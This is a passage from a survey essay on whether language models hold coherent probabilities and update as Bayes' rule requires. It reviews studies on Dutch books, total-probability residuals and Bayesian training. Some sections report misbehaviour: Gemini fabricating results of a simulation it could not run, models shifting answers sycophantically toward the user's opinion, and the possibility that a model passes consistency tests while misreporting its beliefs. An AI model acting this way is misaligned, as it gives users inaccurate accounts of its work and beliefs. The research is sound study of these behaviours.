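Goldstein and Levinstein address the title question of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by examining two things that beliefs involve: internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. If a model has a credence in a statement, different ways of measuring that credence should give about the same number.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that they can give very different numbers. They gave an open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-27B, 160 short texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. They read the probabilities in two ways, from the chances the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and from a number it wrote out. The probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1. The next-word readings missed by 0.293 on average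 and usually summed to too little. The written numbers missed by 0.122 and tended to sum to slightly too much. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word readings gave both the statement and its negation less than 50%, which happened in only 10 pairs with the written numbers. (The model's reasoning mode was off.)

Answers given in separate chats, the harder of the two tests that Filbry and colleagues use, may also fail to fit together. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argued in 2024 that such incoherence is unavoidable for a system that answers by predicting text. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and a model's next-word probabilities are split among three coherent views of how likely they are:

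| View | Model's probability for the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will give 30% for A and 40% for B, as in the first view. But it will give 30% for "A or B", because both other views give that number and their combined probability is 0.6. A bookie who sells the model $100 tickets on A and on B at those prices, and buys one on "A or B" from it, makes a certain $40. Picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities is worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question. A person who was unsure which view was right would average them, weighted by their probabilities, and get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent.

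The argument assumes that no view has a probability of a half or more. Goldstein expects this because a text predictor has to allow for many continuations. But a model could do the averaging first, perhaps in its reasoning mode, and then give nearly all of its next-word probability to "21%". Some models do settle on one answer. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. Its answers were still slightly incoherent, so dividing probability between views can't be the only cause. Goldstein shows how text prediction can produce incoherence, but "never" seems too strong.

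Goldstein also accepts that the argument does not apply within a single conversation. Once a model has given 30% for A and 40% for B, where A and B are mutually exclusive, those answers are part of its prompt, and a model that is certain of the axioms can only answer 70% for "A or B". On this view, any credences belong to the conversation rather than the model, because another conversation might have begun with different numbers.

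A further objection is that credences are supposed to guide action, but the probability a model states may be unrelated to what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* with four medical tasks, two based on real patient records and two on Bayesian networks built by an expert. In one chat, a model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

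If the stated probability sums up everything the model has gathered about a patient, the model's decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the condition in 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the decisions reflect information that the stated probability left out. Decisions added information to some extent in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, and by about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Decisions usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations.

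These tests don't assume anything about how the model values different outcomes, so their results are hard to explain away. Passing them would show only that a model acts as if it held the stated belief, and a sufficiently capable model could pass while misreporting its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities were not especially coherent. The stronger models therefore seem to have something that functions partly as a credence, although it need not stay the same across chats or obey the axioms. The experiments below test elicited probabilities, regardless of what produces them.

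### The first tests

Zhu and Griffiths tested four models in 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, such as Greece leaving the European Union by 2025. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of the two events, A and B, and of their combinations. They then combined the answers into sums like those Costello and Watts had used with people, which should equal 0 under the axioms. As with people, sums that add as many estimates as they subtract came out near 0 on average for all four models, while sums with an extra positive term, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), came out above 0. The models' answers to repeated questions also varied most near 50%, as people's do. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

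Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the pattern comes from training models to predict the next word. Later models are also trained this way, but not all of them show the pattern, so this training doesn't inevitably produce it.

### GPT-5 and 553 people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, published in March 2026, makes the closest comparison with people. The human answers came from an experiment by Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, who questioned 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. Six were about single states, such as "Biden wins Ohio". The other 72 combined outcomes in two states with "and", "or" or "given that", in both orders.

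The later study used the answers of 553 of these people and ran GPT-5 once for each. Each run began with a sentence giving the person's age, sex, education and home state. GPT-5 then received the original instructions, which were to give first impressions and to answer as if the result were unknown.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgements that break the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
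| "Or" judgements lower than one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error for an event and its complement | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error for the four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

An error of 0.248 means, for example, that someone gave Trump and Biden chances of winning Ohio that summed to about 125%. In over a third of the people's conjunction errors, "A and B" got a higher probability than either A or B alone. This was true of only 0.5% of GPT-5's errors.

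GPT-5 could satisfy the complement rule almost perfectly and still break the conjunction rule nearly a fifth of the time. For example, if it gives Biden a 32% chance of winning Ohio and a 35% chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan, it breaks the conjunction rule, even if its probabilities for the four possible outcomes in the two states sum to 1.

Runs in which GPT-5 made more conjunction errors also had more disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. The researchers suggest that a single mechanism produces both, and note the resemblance to an early quantum model of human judgement. A simpler explanation may be that the two errors are the same mistake if GPT-5 follows the complement rule. Giving Biden a 32% chance of winning Ohio but a 35% chance of winning both states is a conjunction error. Under the complement rule, Trump then has a 68% chance of winning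 Ohio but only a 65% chance of winning at least one of the two states, which is a disjunction error.

Several features of the experiment could have affected the comparison:

- The descriptions of people might have made GPT-5 imitate human errors. The researchers found little sign of this, since age, sex and education had no clear effect on its error rates.
- GPT-5 could see only its seven most recent answers. The researchers chose this limit to resemble human memory, but did not try others. The six questions about single states came first, so the model could often see its answer for Trump when it judged Biden's chance in the same state, and subtract. People had those questions together as well, but separate chats would have been a harder test for GPT-5.
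- The model's training text probably included the election result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 of the descriptions, the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. Conjunction errors fell to 12.9%, so knowing the result does not explain the low rate. GPT-5 had also put Trump about 10 points ahead in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply repeating the result.
- GPT-5 ran in its reasoning mode, at the default setting, before giving what were supposed to be first impressions. People who took the time to check their answers might have made fewer errors too.

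The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 is more coherent than people who answer quickly, but weaker evidence about how it compares with people who are trying to be consistent.

### Betting against a model's answers

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next day, such as a return within a certain range. They asked each question in a separate chat. They then used a computer to search, as a bookie would, for the combination of bets at those probabilities with the largest guaranteed profit.

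In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to the return being one or the other. If these probabilities set the prices of tickets that each pay $1 when their event happens, a bookie can buy the first two tickets and sell the third for a guaranteed profit of 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per ticket, because the payouts always cancel.

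On average, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Equivalently, GPT-OSS-120B's answers could on average be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral's required changing at least one answer by 20 points. No model did better than GPT-OSS-120B, including much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

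Even this small incoherence could grow about tenfold when the person asking added an irrelevant remark. The most damaging remark was that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Since the same remark accompanied the questions about an event and its complement, it couldn't justify raising both probabilities. If a model moved each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, an event at 30% would rise to 34% while its complement stayed at 70%, and the two would sum to 104%. Remarks that the person had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70% also increased incoherence.

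Including a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Instructions to count those returns and then apply judgement made them less coherent, as did a recent news headline about the company. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence. This fits Goldstein's point about single conversations, and suggests that GPT-OSS-120B can apply the axioms when it sees the related questions together.

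### The rule of total probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models follow the rule of total probability. This is harder than making two numbers sum to 1, because a model must weigh up a hidden fact. The October study covered seven recent models and asked every question in a separate chat.

One item is about whether a textile plant will close. Careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The *Gazette* reports that the plant will stay open, but its poor record leaves only a 25.8% chance that it is a careful source.

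Reports from the other sources put the odds of closure at about 0.73. If the *Gazette* is careful, its report multiplies these odds by 0.15/0.85, which gives a probability of 11.4%. If it is careless, the report multiplies them by 0.45/0.55, which gives 37.4%. The overall probability of closure is therefore

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked each model for the overall probability and, separately, for each number on the left. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the total calculated from the other answers. Suppose a model gives the correct value for every number on the left but gives 35% as its direct answer. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are −0.619 for 35% and −0.814 for the calculated total of 30.7%, so the residual is 0.195. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A model that wrongly gave the *Gazette* a 50%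 chance of being careful, and gave 24.4% as its direct answer for closure, would have a residual of 0, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other.

A residual might reflect sensitivity to wording instead of a lasting inconsistency. Potash therefore put some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the residuals are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable but has no consistent error. If they are +0.35, +0.30 and +0.25, the inconsistency remains however the question is put. The variance across the three wordings measures the rewording noise. Averaging three wordings still leaves a third of that variance, so the persistent part is

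persistent residual² = average of (mean residual of each item)² − noise variance / 3

| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Clear evidence of a persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Yes |
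| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | Yes |

(The first column ignores signs and covers all 90 items, while the next two come from the smaller set with three wordings and give more weight to large errors.)

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's much more. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. The persistent figures are rough because they are based on only 57 items. The range for Opus is 0 to 0.14, so Opus may be no more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

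The persistent errors differed in direction between models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the totals from its other answers, and Gemini's tended to be lower. This is more evidence against a single human-like bias in all language models, and it means no fixed correction would remove the errors.

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was below 0.1. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still useful as a warning because anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the residual was large, the total was closer to the truth than the direct answer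 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

Longer reasoning did not make the models' answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus wrote the least, at about 400 and 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within the same model. Wordings that led to more reasoning were no more likely to produce a coherent set of answers.

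### Where models still fall short

The models' advantage over people is clearest for simple relations between statements, but even there it varies by model. Qwen's next-word readings violated the complement rule by 0.293, slightly more than people's estimates did in the election study, which used different questions. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's error on the complement rule was only 0.064, but its separate probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average, much like people's subadditive estimates. Qwen's next-word readings for the same labels summed to 0.71.

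Some models may also look coherent because they rarely express much uncertainty, and probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for inconsistency. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight models how likely one everyday event was to follow from another, such as bad traffic after a road accident. The models mostly avoided the middle of the scale, where people often placed their answers. Jev's average error on the complement rule was 0.018 for its most confident answers and 0.142 for its least confident. Potash guarded against the effect of near-certain answers by using only items whose true probabilities were between 10% and 90%.

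The best models are very nearly coherent when the question supplies all the numbers. Their remaining errors occur mostly when they have to supply numbers themselves and combine several uncertain claims. On Potash's hardest items, which described sources only in words such as "almost always correct", the average residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.23 for Opus, or roughly 4 and 6 percentage points near 50%. The average was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

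Language models also make occasional errors in plain calculations. One of Potash's items gave counts for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. Most of those came from the line whose batteries did better with slow charging. In separate chats, DeepSeek gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct rate for each, which combine to give the right answer, 60.5%.

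## Whether language models update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires

A language model's probabilities can be coherent before and after it receives evidence, and the model can still update wrongly, like the doctor who jumped from 1% to 85% after a positive test. Researchers score its updates against either the model's own probabilities or a posterior they calculated themselves.

They ask the model for a prior, two likelihoods and a posterior, each in a separate question, so that its updating can be checked against its own figures. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that two people haggling over a bicycle will agree on a price. It also gives a 60% chance that the seller would offer free delivery if they were going to agree, and a 20% chance if they weren't. The offer triples the odds of agreement from 3:7 to 9:7, so the model should raise its estimate to 56% when told of the offer. If it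 gives 45%, it has updated too little, raising its natural log-odds by 0.65 instead of 1.10. Like Potash's residual, this score doesn't require a right answer, so it works even for moral questions, but it can't detect views that are absurd but consistent with each other.

Alternatively, researchers can supply the prior and likelihoods, so that only one posterior is correct. Filbry and colleagues did this with invented proteins that no training text could mention. In one case, four proteins are equally likely at first, and a test of the sample reads −1.47. The prompt gives the bell curve that each protein's readings follow. At −1.47, the curve's height is 0.354 for "Xylocorein", 0.012 for "Nebulase" and almost zero for the other two, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. With its reasoning mode off, Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64.3%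 and Nebulase 35.7%. It correctly ranked Xylocorein as the most likely protein, but its answer was 0.32 nats from the correct posterior.

### Whether larger models update more consistently

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models update as their own probabilities imply they should. They used models trained only to predict text, not to chat, and took probabilities from their next-word predictions. For example, a text about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and the model assigns probabilities to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". The researchers then insert "I prefer reading social observers" and measure the change in the log-odds between the two names. They compared this change with the one Bayes' rule requires, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They calculated that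 ratio from the probability the model gave the inserted sentence when it came after each author's name.

The score is the correlation between the expected and actual changes over 6,460 such combinations. It ranged from 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 140 million weights to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the score and the logarithm of the number of weights across all the models.

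However, a correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slopes show that the ten models Imran's team tabulated moved too little, only 0.30 to 0.48 times as far as expected. Some of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because random error in the likelihood ratios also flattens the slope.

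Other studies disagree about whether larger models update better. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights and found that the larger ones were better at accumulating evidence over several turns of a conversation. But *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state their priors, likelihoods and posteriors, and found that size made little difference. Mistral 7B was less consistent than two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, and Phi-4, with 14 billion, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Size may matter more for next-word probabilities than for stated ones.

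### What reasoning and code add

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether models' answers were coherent enough to treat as credences. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules, and counted any violation, however small, as a Dutch book:

- An event and its complement must sum to 100%. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan by September and 88% to no blockade.
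- A stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one. Gemini gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbas, and 80% to it controlling at least 75%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures".

In separate chats, the three models tested broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The high rates are partly due to the strict test, which counted a difference of one point as a failure even though the models' settings let answers vary at random between chats. One pair of descriptions was also not quite equivalent, because a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking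 it down". Still, Gemini's answers about Taiwan sum to 123%, which is hard to explain as random variation.

The tests of updating used two games, each with 40 runs. In twenty questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates and rates how well each fits all the answers so far. The researchers also ask it, one question at a time, how likely each animal would be to get each answer. They multiply those likelihoods together and compare the results with the model's ratings, so the model is scored against its own figures. In the protein game, the model chooses up to six experiments to find out which of eight invented proteins it has. The prompt states every probability the model needs, so the correct posterior is known.

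Without reasoning mode, all five models that Filbry's team tested were far from the correct posterior in both games after only a few pieces of evidence. As a result, each model ended up assigning the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than did an exact Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments.

Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on changed the results sharply. In the protein game, their KL divergence fell almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program did. On the Xylocorein example, Gemma wrote out the formula for each bell curve, did the arithmetic and got 96.7%. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens. The models often had the right answer early and then rechecked it for thousands of tokens. In twenty questions, Gemma stayed mostly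 consistent with its own likelihoods for about ten questions.

The researchers then made the proteins' properties depend on each other in ways that leave no formula for the likelihood, so a program has to estimate it by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in one such case, next to a reference posterior also obtained by simulation.

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
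|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini described the simulation that the problem needed and reported invented results, although it had no way to run one. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it replaced each uncertain property with its average and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. This mistake is especially serious because later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Once it could run Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein, and it identified proteins as well as the exact program did. Gemma's reasoning took into account that it could not run code, and it went straight to a rough approximation, so not all reasoning models invent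 results.

Filbry and colleagues also tried a published framework that asks the model only for small likelihoods and does all the updating outside the model. In twenty questions, the three reasoning models did about as well without the framework. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such frameworks may no longer be necessary, but they still recommend keeping an explicit record of the credences, because a new chat starts without them.

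### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

In most conversations, nobody lists the hypotheses or their probabilities, so any updating is implicit. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of updating in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using the flight task, in which an assistant must infer a user's tastes from five rounds of choices. They simulated 624 users, each with a different set of tastes, and had people play the assistant for 48 of them. The table shows how often each assistant recommended the flight that the user preferred.

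| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most models learned little after the first round, and increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 did not help much. People improved more than most models but also fell far short of the Bayesian standard. These models are now old and had no built-in reasoning mode, though asking them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

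Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of three of the smaller models, using ten conversations per simulated user. One version of each model learned to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. After five rounds, all three models scored higher when trained on the program's guesses. Gemma scored 76% with that training, compared with 61% when trained on the users' true choices.

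Qiu's team suggests that the program's guesses teach a model to stay uncertain. Another, simpler reason may be that true choices are a noisy guide when data is limited. Early in a conversation, they depend on tastes that nobody could have inferred yet, whereas the program's guess depends only on what the assistant has seen. With unlimited true choices, a model would also end up predicting as a Bayesian, by the log-loss argument.

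The training carried over to tasks the models had not practised. When choosing hotels, Gemma's accuracy after the last round was 37% before training, 53% after training on true choices and 66% after training on the program's guesses. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%.

Qiu's team also recruited 500 people to act as users. The trained models again improved from round to round, while the original models started well, probably because they assumed that people like cheap flights, but did not improve. Every system was less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match the tastes they had stated. With these human users, the trained models were more accurate than the Bayesian program, which updated exactly but used the wrong likelihoods because it assumed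 perfectly consistent users.

### What the training changes inside a model

A model could imitate the program's recommendations without forming anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to check whether this had happened. The version trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The first version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice.

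They first used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal activity, to try to recover the program's credences about the user's tastes. This worked from the middle layers onwards (layers 15 to 25 of 42) in both trained versions, and the estimates were closer in the one trained on the program's guesses. The probes recovered almost nothing from the original model, so the results in the trained versions did not come simply from fitting the probes.

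A probe may be able to read information that the model doesn't use in its answer. To test this, the researchers averaged the model's activity over many conversations in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as for low prices, and blended that average into its activity in a new conversation. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the program's would. The version trained on the program's guesses matched the program in this way 77% of the time, and the version trained on true choices did so 52% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect. Changing a single layer at a single word had no effect, so the belief is not held in any one place.

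Each version's mistakes could come from poor beliefs or from poor use of them. To distinguish the two, Tsvilodub's team had the exact program choose flights using the beliefs that the probes had recovered. For the version trained on the program's guesses, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%. For the other version, it rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that this version did not make full use of the information it had about the user. Transplanting the better beliefs into it raised its score on the alteration test from 52% to 61%, still well below 77%.

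The researchers conclude that the Bayesian training makes a model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow", but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The model also doesn't seem to update round by round as the program does. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when they blocked the flow of information so that the model could only revise the previous round's conclusion at each round. It fell to 68% when the model could only combine all the rounds at the end. The model probably rereads the whole conversation each time, which Bayes' rule allows because the order of the rounds doesn't affect the posterior.

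### A user's opinion as evidence

People who ask a chatbot for a probability often say what they think. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer to please them. But an opinion can be evidence, so a model that ignored everyone's opinion would also be updating wrongly. If someone is right about such questions 60% of the time, hearing that they expect an event should multiply the model's odds for that event by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, which raises a credence of 50% to 60%.

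Atwell and colleagues tried to separate the two by attributing the same opinion to different people. They asked models how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. For each question, they elicited a posterior with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named stranger's opinion, and then with the stranger's name replaced by "I". Nothing suggested that the user knew more than the stranger, so any further shift was hard to justify as a response to evidence. The table gives the shifts in natural log-odds.

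| Model | Adding a stranger's opinion | Making it the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, a log-odds shift of 1.16 raises the probability to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 raises it to just under 52%. The smallest model ignored strangers and deferred to the user, whereas GPT-4o mini responded to both almost equally. All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

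The study also measured whether opinions moved models away from the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods. Adding an opinion usually increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the other evidence, and reduced it when the model had underreacted. This is largely because an opinion that raises an estimate moves it further from the target if it was too high and closer if it was too low. The target also leaves out the opinion, so a model that gave a stranger's view its proper weight could score worse. The comparison between opinions attributed to "I" and those attributed to a stranger is therefore better evidence of sycophancy.

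Atwell's team then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, with the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, which means that much of the deference had moved to the stranger's opinion. Another method showed the model pairs of answers and rewarded the more Bayesian one. It reduced the total effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.70.

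### Gathering evidence

Most of these tests supply the evidence, but *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML as *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*) uses a game in which players gather their own. Each game has four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round.

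If the first press of button A shows red, the probability that A is biased rises from 25% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. The best next step is to press A again, since it is now the button most likely to be biased. A second red would raise that probability to 52%, while a green would lower it to 11% and make another button the better choice. A player who always presses the button most likely to be biased, and names the most likely one at the end, wins 67.8% of games.

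Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into two parts. They kept the player's presses, replaced the final answer with the most probable button, and recalculated the win rate. The gap between 67.8% and this new rate is the loss from pressing the wrong buttons, and the gap between the new rate and the player's own is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. The 46 people, who played 100 games each, won about 61%, losing 1.5 percentage points through their presses and 5.8 through their conclusions. Models in reasoning mode lost more through their presses (5.1 points) than through their conclusions (2.9). The best model, GPT-5 mini, won about as often as people did.

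Reasoning mode reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Thinking more about the presses was not enough, since one model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more tokens when choosing presses than when choosing its answer. Every model chose presses less well than people did, though for one model the difference was too small to be certain. Models sometimes pressed unavailable buttons, which people's screens prevented them from doing, but reasoning mode still helped conclusions more than presses after the researchers removed the games where this happened.

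### Reasoning as a Bayesian or using a Bayesian tool

The model produced the near-exact posteriors in Filbry's protein game by writing out the calculations. This can still count as reasoning, even if one could object that the model was only operating a Bayesian tool without understanding it. People also need paper for such calculations, and long division on paper is considered reasoning. People may handle everyday questions in a similar way. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system that turns a verbal description of a situation into a small probabilistic model and then does Bayesian inference in it. Its answers matched people's about as closely as people's answers matched each other's.

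It is more useful to test whether a model still updates well when it has not written out the calculation. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open-weight models 64 coin tosses, either as a list of results or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate of the chance of heads moved. A Bayesian would treat the list and the summary as the same evidence. If half of the 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are, the estimate should rise from 50% to 55%. If it rises to 61%, the model is treating the old tosses as if there had been only 20.

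By this measure, the models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as worth 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. When the models first wrote down the counts in their reasoning, they treated both forms as worth 58 to 67 tosses. They followed the written counts even when those were wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and set their confidence in it from whatever text they can reread. This fits the view of a model as a tool better than the view of it as a reasoner with lasting credences. It also suggests that a model should record both a number and how much evidence supports it.

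When a question supplies no numbers, a model has to judge for itself how strong each piece of evidence is. Even if its arithmetic is exact, any error in those judgements will carry through to the answer. Suppose three independent studies each favour a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but a model takes each ratio to be 3. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis a probability of 77% with the right ratios and 96% with the wrong ones.

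Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this kind of judgement with published biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The model is given up to 16 related results, such as the same drug's effect on other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25 (counting only the error on the hypothesis itself). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both reasoning at length, did not do significantly better than that. They ranked a true hypothesis above a false one in about three pairs out of four, but their probabilities were generally too low.

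Part of this may reflect a reasonable prior, because most drugs do not affect most genes and the even split was the researchers' choice. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse. Igoe's team also measured the updates separately from the priors, and found that the models overreacted to evidence, changed their answers depending on the order of the results, and gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work in the same way.

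Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, with proper scores as the reward, and the best version had a Brier score of 0.177. The versions that gave a probability at once did slightly better than the one that reasoned in text first, so good updating does not always require a written calculation. The training also helped with choosing experiments. A program that chose them using the trained model's probabilities learned about 2.5 times as much per experiment as a leading model prompted to choose them. But when they trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Apparently, a model can learn in general how confident to be, but it has to know a field to judge what counts as strong evidence there.

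## Whether coherence makes for good judgement

Suppose two forecasters give credences to a statement and its negation, and the statement turns out to be true. The first forecaster's credences were 0.01 and 0.99, which are coherent but get a Brier score of 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2. The second forecaster's were 0.9 and 0.2, which are incoherent but get a score of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

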